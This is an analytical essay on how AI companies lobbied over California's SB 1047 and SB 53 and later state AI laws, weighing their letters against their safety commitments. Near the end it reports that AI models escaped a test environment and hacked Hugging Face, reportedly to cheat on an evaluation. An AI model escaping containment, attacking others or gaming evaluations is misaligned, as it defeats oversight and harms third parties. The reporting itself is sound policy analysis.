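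Anthropic wrote two letters about the bill. On 23 July it told the chair of the Assembly's appropriations committee that it did not support the bill as written, would support it if the legislature made all the changes Anthropic proposed, and might support it if the legislature made only some. Anthropic (2024) also wrote that the private sector lacks adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risks, an unusual admission for a private company to make in a lobbying letter.

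On 21 August Dario Amodei wrote to Newsom. He described the amended bill as about halfway between the original and Anthropic's version, and said its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though Anthropic (2024) was "not certain of this". He did not ask the governor to sign it. On points that bear directly on OpenAI's case, he accepted that national security risks might in theory be best handled in Washington, but doubted that Congress would act in time, and he thought California could draw on federal guidance in writing its own rules.

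Elon Musk, who runs xAI, was more openly supportive. He posted on X on 26 August that California should probably pass the bill, and that he had advocated regulating AI for more than 20 years. The bill would have bound xAI as soon as it trained a large enough model, so he was supporting rules that could have burdened his own company. But he was suing OpenAI at the time. His post also didn't discuss the bill's clauses, so it is weaker evidence of how a company would behave under them than Anthropic's letters are.

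### What the trade groups wrote

Industry associations opposed the bill more uniformly than the labs did, and the amendments did little to change their position. The California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024), which a coalition sent to legislators about a week after the amendments, called the bill so flawed that "no amount of fine-tuning or clarification" could fix it. In September, a coalition letter published by CCIA (2024) warned the governor not to presume that the amendments had made "any significant improvements". The Software & Information Industry Association and the Consumer Technology Association asked for a veto in a joint letter (SIIA, 2024), which argued that standards for measuring the risk of frontier models did not exist.

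Some of the coalition's claims do not match the final text. The Chamber wrote that developers would be liable for any potential harm from a model that someone else built on theirs, but under the bill, the original model had to have caused or materially enabled the harm. The alert also listed automated phishing campaigns among the "critical harms", but a phishing campaign would have counted only if it caused mass casualties, $500 million in damage or comparably serious harm. Other complaints were accurate, including that cloud providers would have to collect identifying information from customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model. Anthropic also wanted that requirement removed.

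The Chamber cited the fact that "many of our members have signed on to the White House voluntary commitments" as a reason to prefer a national approach to a state law. Those commitments were meant to fill the gap until a law passed, but the Chamber used them to argue against passing one. Kwon's letter similarly listed them among existing federal efforts. Critics who worry that voluntary commitments delay binding rules can point to these two documents as a concrete example.

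It is harder to say what any of this reveals about a particular lab. NetChoice, whose members include Google and Meta, called mass-casualty harms from AI "theoretical" in its joint letter, though both companies had publicly acknowledged such risks. Either they disagreed with their association, or they were willing to let it make an argument they would not have signed. R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* lists the letter's other signatories, which include think tanks and a group representing startups, so the labs may have had little influence on the wording. Meta has a closer connection to the AI Alliance, which it launched with IBM and which also favoured a veto.

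### Anthropic's amendments and the final text

Anthropic's July letter can be compared with the final bill line by line. The table sets its main requests beside the result.

| Anthropic's request, July 2024 | Final bill |
|---|---|
| Make the quality of a developer's protocol a factor in judging reasonable care | Yes |
| Remove references to perjury and criminal penalties | Yes |
| Remove uniform pricing rules for computing power and AI models | Yes |
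| Have developers publish a redacted protocol instead of filing it with a new agency | Yes, but the Attorney General may see the full version |
| Narrow the penalties available before any harm occurs | Yes, and further than Anthropic asked, though court orders remain |
| Abolish the planned Frontier Model Division | Partly: an existing agency takes over its main powers |
| Relax the demand for precise, reproducible tests | Partly: developers record tests before release instead of before training |
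| Set a clear cost threshold for fine-tuning, at $10 million or 10% of the original model's cost, whichever is greater | Partly: $10 million, without the 10% alternative |
| Remove customer checks by cloud providers | No |
| Limit whistleblower protection to false statements and breaches of the protocol | No |
| Allow 15 days to report an incident | No, 72 hours |
| Remove the catch-all category of critical harm | No |

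Wiener believed he had "addressed the core concerns expressed by Anthropic and many others", according to Platformer's *California's controversial AI bill is on the verge of becoming law*. The most important change limited enforcement before harm. In the July version, a developer had to provide "reasonable assurance" that its model would not cause a catastrophe, and the state could sue for large penalties even if nothing had gone wrong. The amendments replaced that phrase with "reasonable care" and confined civil penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat. Nathan Calvin, who worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, presented this in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* as a response to worries about premature enforcement.

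Suppose a lab published a protocol promising to test a model for bioweapons capability, then released the model without the test, and nobody was hurt. Under the July version of the bill, the state could have sued for a penalty. Under the final version, it could have asked a court to order the test, but it could not have obtained a civil penalty unless the release posed an imminent threat. The final bill was weaker on this point than Anthropic's own proposal, which would have kept penalties for this case. Failure to implement a protocol was one of three situations in which Anthropic still wanted enforcement before harm occurred.

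Whether the amendments improved the bill depends partly on how much anyone knew about testing frontier models in 2024. Anthropic argued that nobody knew enough to write rules about it. Its leaders had spent months drafting the company's safety framework and still found many ambiguities when it was first applied to a product. Officials who had never built such a model might have prescribed the wrong tests and fined companies for doing something better. Liability would let the labs choose their own methods and make failure expensive. Some amendments also strengthened the bill by requiring developers to publish their protocols and audit reports, making the rules for auditors binding, and letting the Attorney General seek penalties against auditors who lied.

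Others thought the amendments weakened the bill too much. Consumer Watchdog, a California advocacy group, pointed out that the Attorney General could no longer sue for negligence before a catastrophe. It also claimed that court orders would be available only after a catastrophe, which the bill's text does not support. Anthropic complained that the state could still seek orders before any harm. But the group was right about penalties, and its objection has merit. A fine or a damages award after a mass-casualty event does nothing for the dead, and the damage could exceed what the company could pay. In its July letter, Anthropic recommended its approach to sceptics because they "can choose not to mitigate against risks they don't believe in" at their own peril. But deterrence works least well on an overconfident lab, and the public would bear most of that peril.

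The amendments therefore made the bill more transparent and easier for labs to accept, but left it with less power over a lab that cut corners and got away with it by luck. Court orders would have filled part of that gap if the Attorney General had learned of the problem in time, so the whistleblower clauses mattered. Anthropic had wanted those clauses narrower because it feared that broad protection would lead to spurious disclosures that leaked its intellectual property.

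Earlier changes had already narrowed the bill. A previous draft also covered models trained with less computing if their capabilities were similar to those that 10^26 operations would have produced in 2024. thezvi, in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, blamed industry lobbyists and exaggerated claims for the removal of this clause, which he thought severely weakened the bill. Wiener then added the $100 million condition to reassure startups, as Transformer's *Wiener* reported. By late August the Chamber was objecting that the bill defined covered models by computing power and cost instead of capability. The original clause would have partly answered that objection, although "similar capabilities" is a vaguer test for a company to apply than a count of operations.

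### Had OpenAI already promised this?

Wiener's main reply to OpenAI was that his bill asked labs to do "what they've already committed to doing", which was to test their large models for catastrophic risk. This is accurate about the testing duty, since OpenAI had promised such testing at the White House. The safety protocol the bill required also resembled what labs had committed to in Seoul, and Anthropic's July letter described the bill's protocols as broadly similar in spirit to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, among others.

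The bill's ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk also had a counterpart in the Seoul promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks a company could not bring below its thresholds. OpenAI would set its own thresholds under that promise, whereas a court could decide what risk was unreasonable under the bill. The duty to protect models against theft overlapped with the White House commitments too, which included safeguards for unreleased model weights, the numbers that training produces and that are needed to run a copy of the model.

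But other parts of the bill went beyond anything OpenAI had promised. It had not agreed to undergo yearly outside audits, report incidents to a state prosecutor within 72 hours, have an executive sign a statement of compliance, build a full shutdown capability, or let employees take their concerns to state officials. The bill also covered models that a company used internally, which the 2023 testing promise left out. Wiener's reply therefore accurately described the bill's central duties but not the whole bill.

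OpenAI could have made this distinction by accepting the testing and publication duties and objecting to the deadline, the audits or the liability. That would have been consistent with its commitments, and Anthropic's July letter came close to it. Kwon's argument about federal authority instead applied equally to the duties OpenAI had promised to meet and those it had not. On the earlier worked example, OpenAI's letter falls somewhere between opposing a merely contested bill and fighting a duty already promised. It reflects worse on OpenAI than Meta's letter does on Meta, since Meta at least identified obligations that it thought it could not meet.

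A company that means to keep its promise may still not want it written into law, but that would explain a request for softer wording better than it explains Kwon's request to leave the whole subject to Congress.

### The former employees' letter

Saunders and Kokotajlo had a more personal reason to care about the whistleblower clauses. In *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers*, they wrote that OpenAI had demanded that they sign away their right ever to criticise the company or lose vested equity worth millions of dollars. They also claimed that the company had fired a colleague partly for raising security concerns. They wrote that OpenAI's complaints about the bill did not seem to be "in good faith".

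The legal gap they described was real. LAist explained that California law already protected employees who reported violations of state law. But if no law requires a lab to test its models, an employee who sees it skip a test has no violation to report. SB 1047 would have closed that gap by making the tests compulsory and protecting people who reported dangerous models. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection opened its analysis of the bill with a passage from "A Right to Warn", an open letter by current and former OpenAI employees. LAist reported that lawmakers widened the whistleblower protections after the committee recommended doing so in June.

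Their argument about relocation was less careful. They recalled that OpenAI had made the same threat over the European Union's AI Act and had not carried it out. In his letter, Kwon predicted that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave California, and quoted Representative Zoe Lofgren's warning that companies might incorporate elsewhere or not release models in the state, but he did not threaten that OpenAI itself would leave. The precedent is a reason to doubt such predictions, but it does not show that Kwon's was insincere.

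An OpenAI spokesperson told TechCrunch that the two men had mischaracterised the company's position, and repeated that frontier safety rules belonged at the federal level. Spokesperson Liz Bourgeois had earlier told LAist, when asked about Kokotajlo's comments and the company's treatment of whistleblowers, that company policy protected employees' right to raise issues. That policy is a voluntary commitment, like the others, and cannot give employees a protected route to the Attorney General. OpenAI's answers did not address the claim that it had already agreed to most of what the bill required.

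The former employees left OpenAI in protest, so they are not neutral. Their accusation of bad faith also rests partly on an inference about what the company knew. But they had inside knowledge of the company, and they described specific conduct that outsiders could investigate.

### Objections from outside the labs

Some of the bill's most important critics were members of Congress rather than AI labs. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) sent several letters, including one on 7 August in which Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, told Wiener that she rarely contacted the state legislature about its bills but felt obliged to this time. A week later, eight Democratic members of Congress from California urged Newsom to veto the bill if it reached him. Fortune (2024) reported that Nancy Pelosi, the former House Speaker, called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed".

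Lofgren's side also took account of the amendments. In a letter of 19 August to the Speaker of the Assembly, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) thanked the bill's author for added flexibility and clarity but still found "substantial problems with the underlying construct of the bill". They thought the standards and evaluations it relied on were underdeveloped. Sherman made a similar complaint about missing standards, and Anthropic said in July that best practices were still a subject of original scientific research. Because several members of Congress and a company that came to favour the bill made the same technical point as Meta, Meta's use of it is weak evidence about Meta's character. The members of Congress had their own reasons to protect an industry that employs many Californians, but they had no release schedule to defend.

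Academics were divided over the bill. Fortune (2024) reported in July that Andrew Ng, who founded Google Brain, and Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor, opposed it along with Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief scientist. LeCun's job makes him a weak example of independent opposition. Critics argued that the bill regulated models instead of their uses, which left developers afraid of liability for what customers did with the models. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, supported the bill. Hinton called its approach "very sensible" and wanted legislation "with real teeth".

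The developers of open models had perhaps the strongest case. A company that runs its model on its own servers can monitor users and withdraw the model, but a developer that publishes its weights can do neither, because anyone can keep a copy and retrain it. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, and the research group EleutherAI joined Mozilla (2024) in a letter on 8 August. They accepted that responsibility for safe AI should be shared, but wanted it allocated in a tailored and proportionate way. Mozilla (2024) described its dialogue with Wiener's team about changes that might reduce the harm as open and constructive.

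Wiener made some concessions to them. The shutdown duty applied only to copies under the developer's control, and anyone who spent more than $10 million fine-tuning a model became responsible as a developer. But the original developer still had to take reasonable care that cheaper modifications by others did not create an unreasonable risk. For a sufficiently dangerous model, that could have meant not publishing the weights. Supporters could reply that this was the purpose of the bill. The disagreement is about how much openness is worth, and people can take either side in good faith.

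In his veto message, Newsom added another kind of objection, mainly that the bill selected models by size and cost instead of by risk (Office of the Governor of California, 2024). He also noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. According to the summary in Longterm Wiki's *SB 1047*, a small model making decisions in a dangerous setting would escape the rules, while a large one doing harmless work would have to follow them.

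This is a fair criticism of a general AI law. It is weaker against a bill about mass-casualty weapons and autonomous crime, because how much a model can help with those depends more on its capabilities than on the setting its developer intended it for. The setting still matters, since safeguards can keep a capable model from helping the wrong people, but the intended use offers little protection once the model's weights are stolen or published. Computing power was an imperfect measure of capability, but a company could calculate it before training began.

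The veto did not vindicate OpenAI's letter either. In his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Senator Scott Wiener welcomed the governor's agreement that the risks were real and that California had a role in managing them, which OpenAI had disputed. He also complained that Newsom's office had not offered its criticisms in time to amend the bill, and warned that voluntary commitments "are not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public". Newsom then convened a working group of experts, whose report became the basis of SB 53. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) described that bill as much narrower than SB 1047.

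### The limits of a public letter

A signed letter records a company's position on a particular date, along with reasons that others can check. Readers can therefore tell that the Chamber overstated the liability clause and that Kwon did not challenge the substance of the duties. The date matters too, because Anthropic opposed the July bill but leaned towards the August one, and an account that mentioned only one of its letters would mislead.

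The letters do not show how hard a company worked for the outcome it described. A lab could write a mild letter and lobby fiercely in private, or the reverse. If OpenAI proposed amendments in its talks with Wiener's staff, it acted more like Anthropic than its letter suggests.

The letters also cannot settle motive, because honest and evasive companies have the same reason to choose respectable arguments. A company's requests are more revealing. Anthropic asked for narrower whistleblower protection, more time to report incidents and no new state agency, all of which would have made things easier for the company. Readers can hold this against Anthropic because it set out its requests in detail. Google's position is available here only as a one-sentence reported summary, so critics have much less to work with. Simply counting self-serving requests would therefore favour the companies that disclosed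 the fewest.

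## SB 53 and the state laws that followed it

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, dropped or softened the parts of SB 1047 that critics had attacked most, including the duty of care, the new state board and the large penalties. In his signing statement, Newsom described the law as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

The table compares the vetoed bill with the enacted text in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025).

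| | SB 1047, final version | SB 53, as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 training operations, at a cost above $100 million | More than 10^26 training operations, including later fine-tuning |
| Developers covered | Anyone who trains such a model, or spends over $10 million on a large fine-tuning run | Main duties fall on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
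| Harm in question | Mass casualties, or $500 million in damage from listed causes | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident |
| Safety plan | Write, follow and publish it, with redactions | The same |
| Dangerous models | No release if there is an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No ban on release |
| Shutdown capability | Required | Not required |
| Audits | Yearly, by an independent auditor, from 2026 | None, but the developer must describe how it uses outside assessors |
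| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, to the Attorney General | Within 15 days, to the Office of Emergency Services; within 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk |
| Maximum civil penalty | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30%, after harm or an imminent threat | $1 million per violation, with no need to show harm |
| Liability for harm | Duty to take reasonable care | No new duty, but other laws still apply |
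| Protected whistleblowers | Employees generally | Employees who work on the risk of serious incidents |

SB 53 is stricter than SB 1047 in one respect, since a large developer that skips a test it promised to run can face a civil penalty even if nobody is hurt. A company with less than $500 million in revenue that trains a frontier model must publish a short report on the model and notify the state of serious incidents, but it faces no civil penalty if it fails to.

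In most other respects, SB 53 made existing practice compulsory. The legislature found that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that some reported too little or too inconsistently. Arguing for the bill in a letter reproduced in the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), a coalition of supporters told senators that the duties on large companies were "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing".

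Bad drafting is therefore a weaker excuse for opposing SB 53 than it was for opposing SB 1047, but one drafting objection is still serious. Because the law penalises a developer for breaking its own framework, it gives developers a reason to write vague ones. A lab with a detailed framework risks more penalties than a lab that promises only to "consider" appropriate safeguards. That is a reason to ask for minimum standards, which would strengthen the law.

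### What Wiener removed before the signature

Wiener rewrote parts of the bill on 5 September 2025, a week before the Assembly passed it by 45 votes to 7. Some passages in the Senate's analysis still describe the older text, which would have let the Attorney General widen the definition of a large developer by regulation. Under the final law, the Department of Technology can only send the legislature recommended changes once a year. The older text also would have sent incident reports to the Attorney General instead of the emergency services office. An earlier version would have required outside audits from 2030.

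The bill's scope also narrowed. Chamber of Progress, a technology trade association, had attacked a threshold of $100 million in computing costs, and the final version used the revenue test instead. KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, reported that the amendments limited the bill to large AI programs. Politico reported "apparent input" from OpenAI and others on the changes. If OpenAI did contribute, it helped to shape a bill it had not endorsed.

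### What OpenAI offered in place of state compliance

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote to Newsom on 11 August 2025, and the company published the letter the next day. *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025) does not name SB 53. It asks California to consider a developer compliant with state requirements if the developer either signs a parallel framework, such as the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, or enters into a safety agreement with a federal agency.

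These options vary widely in strength. Signing the EU code is voluntary, but a binding statute backs it, and it calls for safety frameworks, risk assessments and incident reports much like SB 53's. A company that proposed only this option would have offered to follow one demanding set of rules instead of two. However, its reports would have gone to Brussels, and California's Attorney General could not have enforced the rules.

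An agreement with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation is much weaker. The centre evaluates models for national security risks, and companies work with it by choice. OpenAI and Anthropic already had agreements with it, so a law containing Lehane's exemption might have placed no new duty on either. He proposed the two options as alternatives, so a developer could have chosen the weaker one.

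Lehane also argued that federal agencies have security expertise and access to sensitive information that let them run tests a state cannot. He was right, but SB 53 did not require California to test anything. He warned that state AI regulation could have effects like those of California's environmental review law, which OpenAI blamed for making housing much harder to build. That comparison fits a licensing system better than SB 53's requirement that companies publish and follow their own plans.

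The legislature adopted a small part of the idea. The Office of Emergency Services may let a developer report incidents under a federal rule instead of the state one, but only if the federal rule is at least substantially equivalent. A developer that chooses this option and breaks the federal rule also violates SB 53. This lets the state avoid duplicate paperwork without accepting a signature as proof of compliance.

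Accounts differ on whether OpenAI opposed SB 53. Jason Kwon, the strategy chief who had signed the company's letter against SB 1047, later wrote on X that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 and had offered comments on harmonising it with other standards. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, says that the company lobbied against it. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* makes the narrower claim that OpenAI did not support the bill until Newsom had signed it. Kwon is right that OpenAI's letter on SB 53 did not ask for a veto, but the exemption it requested would have removed most of the bill's force against the company, so in practice the letter differed little from opposition.

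The letter reflects worse on OpenAI than its letter on SB 1047 did, because this time the company had already promised to meet, or was already meeting, nearly every major duty. The EU option counts somewhat in OpenAI's favour.

### Anthropic, Meta, Google and the trade groups

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, three days after Wiener's amendments and before the final votes. KQED reported that it was the first large AI company to do so. Most of Anthropic's reservations were that the bill did too little. It would have preferred a federal law. It worried that a threshold based on computing power might miss some powerful models, wanted developers to publish more detail about their tests, and thought regulators should be able to update the rules. Wiener had just removed a power of that kind from the bill.

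Dario Amodei told KQED that the required transparency was "something that Anthropic actually already does", so the company's endorsement is limited evidence that it would accept rules requiring it to change. He also said that Anthropic did not want to stifle competition "or even just be accused of" it. David Sacks made that accusation a month later. Anthropic did commit itself before the vote, when the outcome was uncertain and its support could still have made a difference.

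The Senate's analysis of SB 53 does not list Meta, Google, OpenAI or Anthropic among the bill's supporters or opponents, though Anthropic had endorsed it a day before the list was verified. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google and Meta, opposed the bill, as did the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Business Software Alliance. After the signing, Meta called SB 53 a positive step towards balanced regulation. It could have said so earlier, while its own trade association was lobbying against the bill.

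The Senate's analysis presents Chamber of Progress's letter as the case against the bill. The letter's complaint about the $100 million threshold no longer applied to the amended text. It also warned of a heavy burden on startups, although most would never have trained a model large enough for the bill to cover. Its stronger objection was that "evading control" is hard to define, and that companies might be investigated for what a model could do instead of what it had done. SB 53 only partly addresses this. It penalises false statements, missing documents, unreported incidents and failures to follow a safety framework, but not dangerous capabilities themselves. A developer must still decide when a model has begun to evade its control.

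### OpenAI's subpoenas to nonprofits

While SB 53 was still before the legislature, OpenAI served subpoenas on some of its critics. It did so as part of a lawsuit Elon Musk had brought over its plan to become a more conventional for-profit business, since a party to a lawsuit can demand documents from outsiders. The recipients included Encode, a small advocacy group and one of the bill's three official sponsors, and Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, who had previously worked on SB 1047.

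Calvin wrote on X in October 2025 that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home with the subpoena as he and his wife sat down to dinner. He said OpenAI had demanded his private messages with California legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees. He believed the company was using the Musk case as a pretext to intimidate its critics and imply that Musk was behind them. Encode denied that Musk funded it.

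Kwon replied that Encode had joined the litigation on Musk's side, and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding the group and why it had become involved. Encode had filed a brief in December 2024 supporting Musk's attempt to block the restructuring. This explains why OpenAI asked about Musk's money, but it is a weaker reason to ask for messages with legislators, which have little to do with whether OpenAI could lawfully restructure. A litigator might answer that such messages could reveal Musk's influence on the campaign, and that lawyers often ask for more than they expect to get.

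Subpoenas to other groups make the explanation harder to accept, because at least one reportedly asked for information OpenAI would not need to answer a question about Musk. NBC News counted at least seven nonprofits that had received subpoenas. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group that also supported SB 53, said OpenAI had asked him for a list of the journalists, congressional offices and former employees with whom his group had discussed the restructuring.

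Some of the criticism came from inside OpenAI. Joshua Achiam, then its head of mission alignment, wrote on X that "this doesn't seem great" and that OpenAI must not become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one". He added that he might be risking his career by saying so. His public criticism is some evidence that dissent is possible at OpenAI, but his worry about his career is evidence against this.

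The subpoenas are more direct evidence about self-custody than a letter about a bill. When a company checks its own safety, the public depends on outsiders to notice what the company misses or hides. A small group that must pay lawyers to answer a demand for its correspondence has less time for that work, whatever the company's motive. OpenAI's motive remains disputed. Trustworthy companies also employ aggressive litigators, and nobody outside OpenAI knows who chose the recipients or why.

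### Alleged breaches and the first lawsuit

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and within six weeks the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking it. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes the dispute, which concerned the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. It was the first model OpenAI had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. The framework called for special safeguards at this level to prevent a model from deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without them.

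OpenAI denied any violation. It said the safeguards were needed only when high cyber risk occurred together with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It conceded the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said the safety report published with the model had clarified it. Its tests had not found long-range autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex, but OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure that ability and relied on proxies. Calvin said he had read the documents and did not find the wording ambiguous.

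If a lab can interpret its own safety framework, it can resolve an ambiguity in favour of releasing a model that is ready, and so keep much of the freedom it had under a voluntary commitment. SB 53 partly limits that freedom. Its ban on misleading statements makes an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith, but the text has no such exception for failing to comply with the framework itself. A court could therefore decide that OpenAI had misread its own rules, however honestly, and set the penalty according to how serious the violation was. The office of California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would not confirm or deny any investigation.

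Johnston and Calvin are both interested parties, since OpenAI had subpoenaed them the year before. But their argument relies on published documents, so readers can check it for themselves. Johnston called the alleged breach embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little of companies, "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

In July 2026 two of OpenAI's models escaped an isolated test environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, reportedly to find information that would help them cheat on an evaluation. The Next Web, citing Politico, reported that SB 53's rules on disclosure and enforcement did not cover the incident, and that OpenAI had revealed it voluntarily. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days.

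The statute's definition of a critical safety incident helps explain how this could happen. Loss of control over a model or theft of its weights counts if it causes death or bodily injury. Other harm counts if it reaches the law's catastrophic scale. Deception counts if a model deceives its developer to subvert its controls in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk, unless an evaluation was designed to elicit the behaviour. An autonomous break-in at another company that hurts nobody can fall outside all of these categories.

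Bonta nevertheless sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, after announcing an investigation and then serving the company with a subpoena in September. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), his office called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had chosen to use a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports claims of public nuisance and violations of the state's Unfair Competition Law. Neither account mentions a claim under SB 53, nor does the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

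The remedies may help explain why. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the conduct, but under SB 53 he could get only a capped civil penalty. His complaint also alleges that OpenAI's safety promises are deceptive. That claim is close to SB 53's ban on misleading statements, but under the older law he can make it without proving anything about catastrophic risk.

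OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said that the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major lab had identified, and pointed to the reports and new safeguards that OpenAI had published since the attack. Bonta's allegations remain unproven. The case suggests that general law can reach a lab without a special statute, which gives some support to opponents of state AI laws. But Bonta's office complains that it does not know the full scope of the problem because OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions. Prosecutors who must rely on a company to tell them what happened need reporting rules broad enough to cover the incident.

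Outsiders will struggle to judge how well SB 53 works. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the state will publish only anonymous, aggregated summaries, starting in 2027. The public therefore could not tell whether a particular lab had reported several incidents or wrongly failed to report any. The Department of Justice expected to need about $2 million a year and eight staff for its part of the law, and told legislators that it could not do the work without new funding.

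### New York, Illinois and the California bills of 2026

New York's RAISE Act began as a stronger bill than SB 53 but ended up close to it. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred a developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Hochul signed it in December only after the sponsors agreed to amend it. The amended law dropped the ban on release, adopted SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold, and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million.

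It was not a mere copy. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services oversees them. OpenAI and Anthropic both expressed support when Hochul signed it, while calling for a federal law. OpenAI's support for the amended law says little about what it thought of the version that contained the ban. (Alex Bores, who wrote the Act with Andrew Gounardes, later became a target of the industry's election spending.)

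The difference between OpenAI and Anthropic is clearer in Illinois, because the state considered bills with opposing aims. WIRED reported in April 2026 that OpenAI supported SB 3444, which would have shielded frontier model developers from liability for catastrophic harm if they had not caused it intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports. Anthropic told the magazine that it opposed the bill because transparency should come with accountability.

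SB 3444 would have turned SB 53's duty to publish into a legal defence. For example, if a lab published a thorough safety report and then carelessly failed to notice that a model could design a pathogen, victims of an attack could have sued under ordinary negligence law. Under SB 3444, the lab could have escaped liability unless the victims proved recklessness. One argument for such a shield is that the threat of unlimited damages might discourage labs from releasing useful models or recording what they know about risks. But no lab had promised to publish reports in exchange for immunity. Anthropic had argued in 2024 for liability as the main incentive for care, so its opposition to SB 3444 was consistent with that position.

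The other Illinois bill, SB 315, includes the outside audits that SB 53 omitted. OpenAI was backing it by June 2026, and The Next Web described both the Illinois and New York laws as stricter than California's. OpenAI could consistently support both SB 315 and SB 3444 that spring, since a company may accept more inspection if it expects less liability in return, and a single audit rule is cheaper to plan for than an unknown number of lawsuits. Still, in this period OpenAI more readily supported checks on its conduct than requirements to pay for harm.

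In September 2026 OpenAI endorsed four more California bills. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) describes two of them as parts of a system for independent assessment. SB 813 would create a process for designating organisations qualified to assess AI risks, and AB 1405 would set registration, independence and transparency rules for AI auditors. Anthropic reportedly backed both. As Lehane describes them, the bills place direct duties on auditors, and neither would require a lab to hire one.

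The third bill, AB 1864, regulates companies that synthesise genes. Only SB 1119, which covers companion chatbots for children and teenagers, would place heavy duties on OpenAI itself, including independent audits, but it does not concern catastrophic risk. Within weeks, Bonta's office described SB 1119 as enacted. The legislature had already passed all four bills when Lehane wrote, so OpenAI's endorsement could influence only the governor's decision.

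xAI went to court instead. In December 2025 it sued Bonta over a California law that requires companies to disclose what data they used to train generative AI, which it called a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). It later sued over Colorado's AI Act, a 2024 law meant to prevent discrimination by automated systems in decisions such as hiring and lending. The Justice Department sued as well.

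Colorado replaced its AI Act before any court ruled on the suits against it. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that Governor Jared Polis signed the new law, which relies mainly on giving people notice, on 14 May 2026. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, said the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements". Colorado had already postponed the original Act before xAI sued, so the company's influence on the outcome is uncertain.

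These suits are weak evidence about how xAI would handle catastrophic risk, because neither law concerned the severe risks it had promised in Seoul to manage. Musk had also backed SB 1047, which was stricter than anything now in force in California. The suit over training data is more relevant because SB 53 also relies on disclosure. But SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets, which would address much of xAI's complaint if the company made it against that law.

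### Why OpenAI changed its position

On 21 August 2026 OpenAI asked California to make SB 53 stricter. In a LinkedIn post quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, it proposed that developers monitor models "under training or evaluation" for behaviour that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. It also proposed stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development. The Next Web described OpenAI as the first major lab to seek changes to the law. A year earlier, OpenAI had asked California to treat a federal agreement as compliance.

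Weaker bills explain part of this change. OpenAI accepted SB 53 after Wiener had removed the audits and the power to widen the bill's scope, and it accepted the RAISE Act after New York had dropped the ban on release. But weaker bills alone don't explain why OpenAI sought a stricter SB 53 or supported audits in Illinois. The idea that the company's tolerance for regulation stayed the same fits 2025 much better than 2026.

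The timing of the August request is consistent with a response to public pressure. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July. Hugging Face's chief executive called for mandatory disclosure on 3 August, and the next day several state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI about the attack (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). The request came seventeen days after the letter, and its definition of a reportable incident matched the incident OpenAI had just suffered. California's legislative session had only days left, so an amendment had little chance of passing, and Politico reported doubts that it could pass in time.

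But pressure over the hack cannot explain the 3 June policy agenda, which backed three state laws several weeks before the attack. The late August timing does not prove insincerity either, because it fits a company that had spent a month working out what had gone wrong as well as one that cared mainly about appearances.

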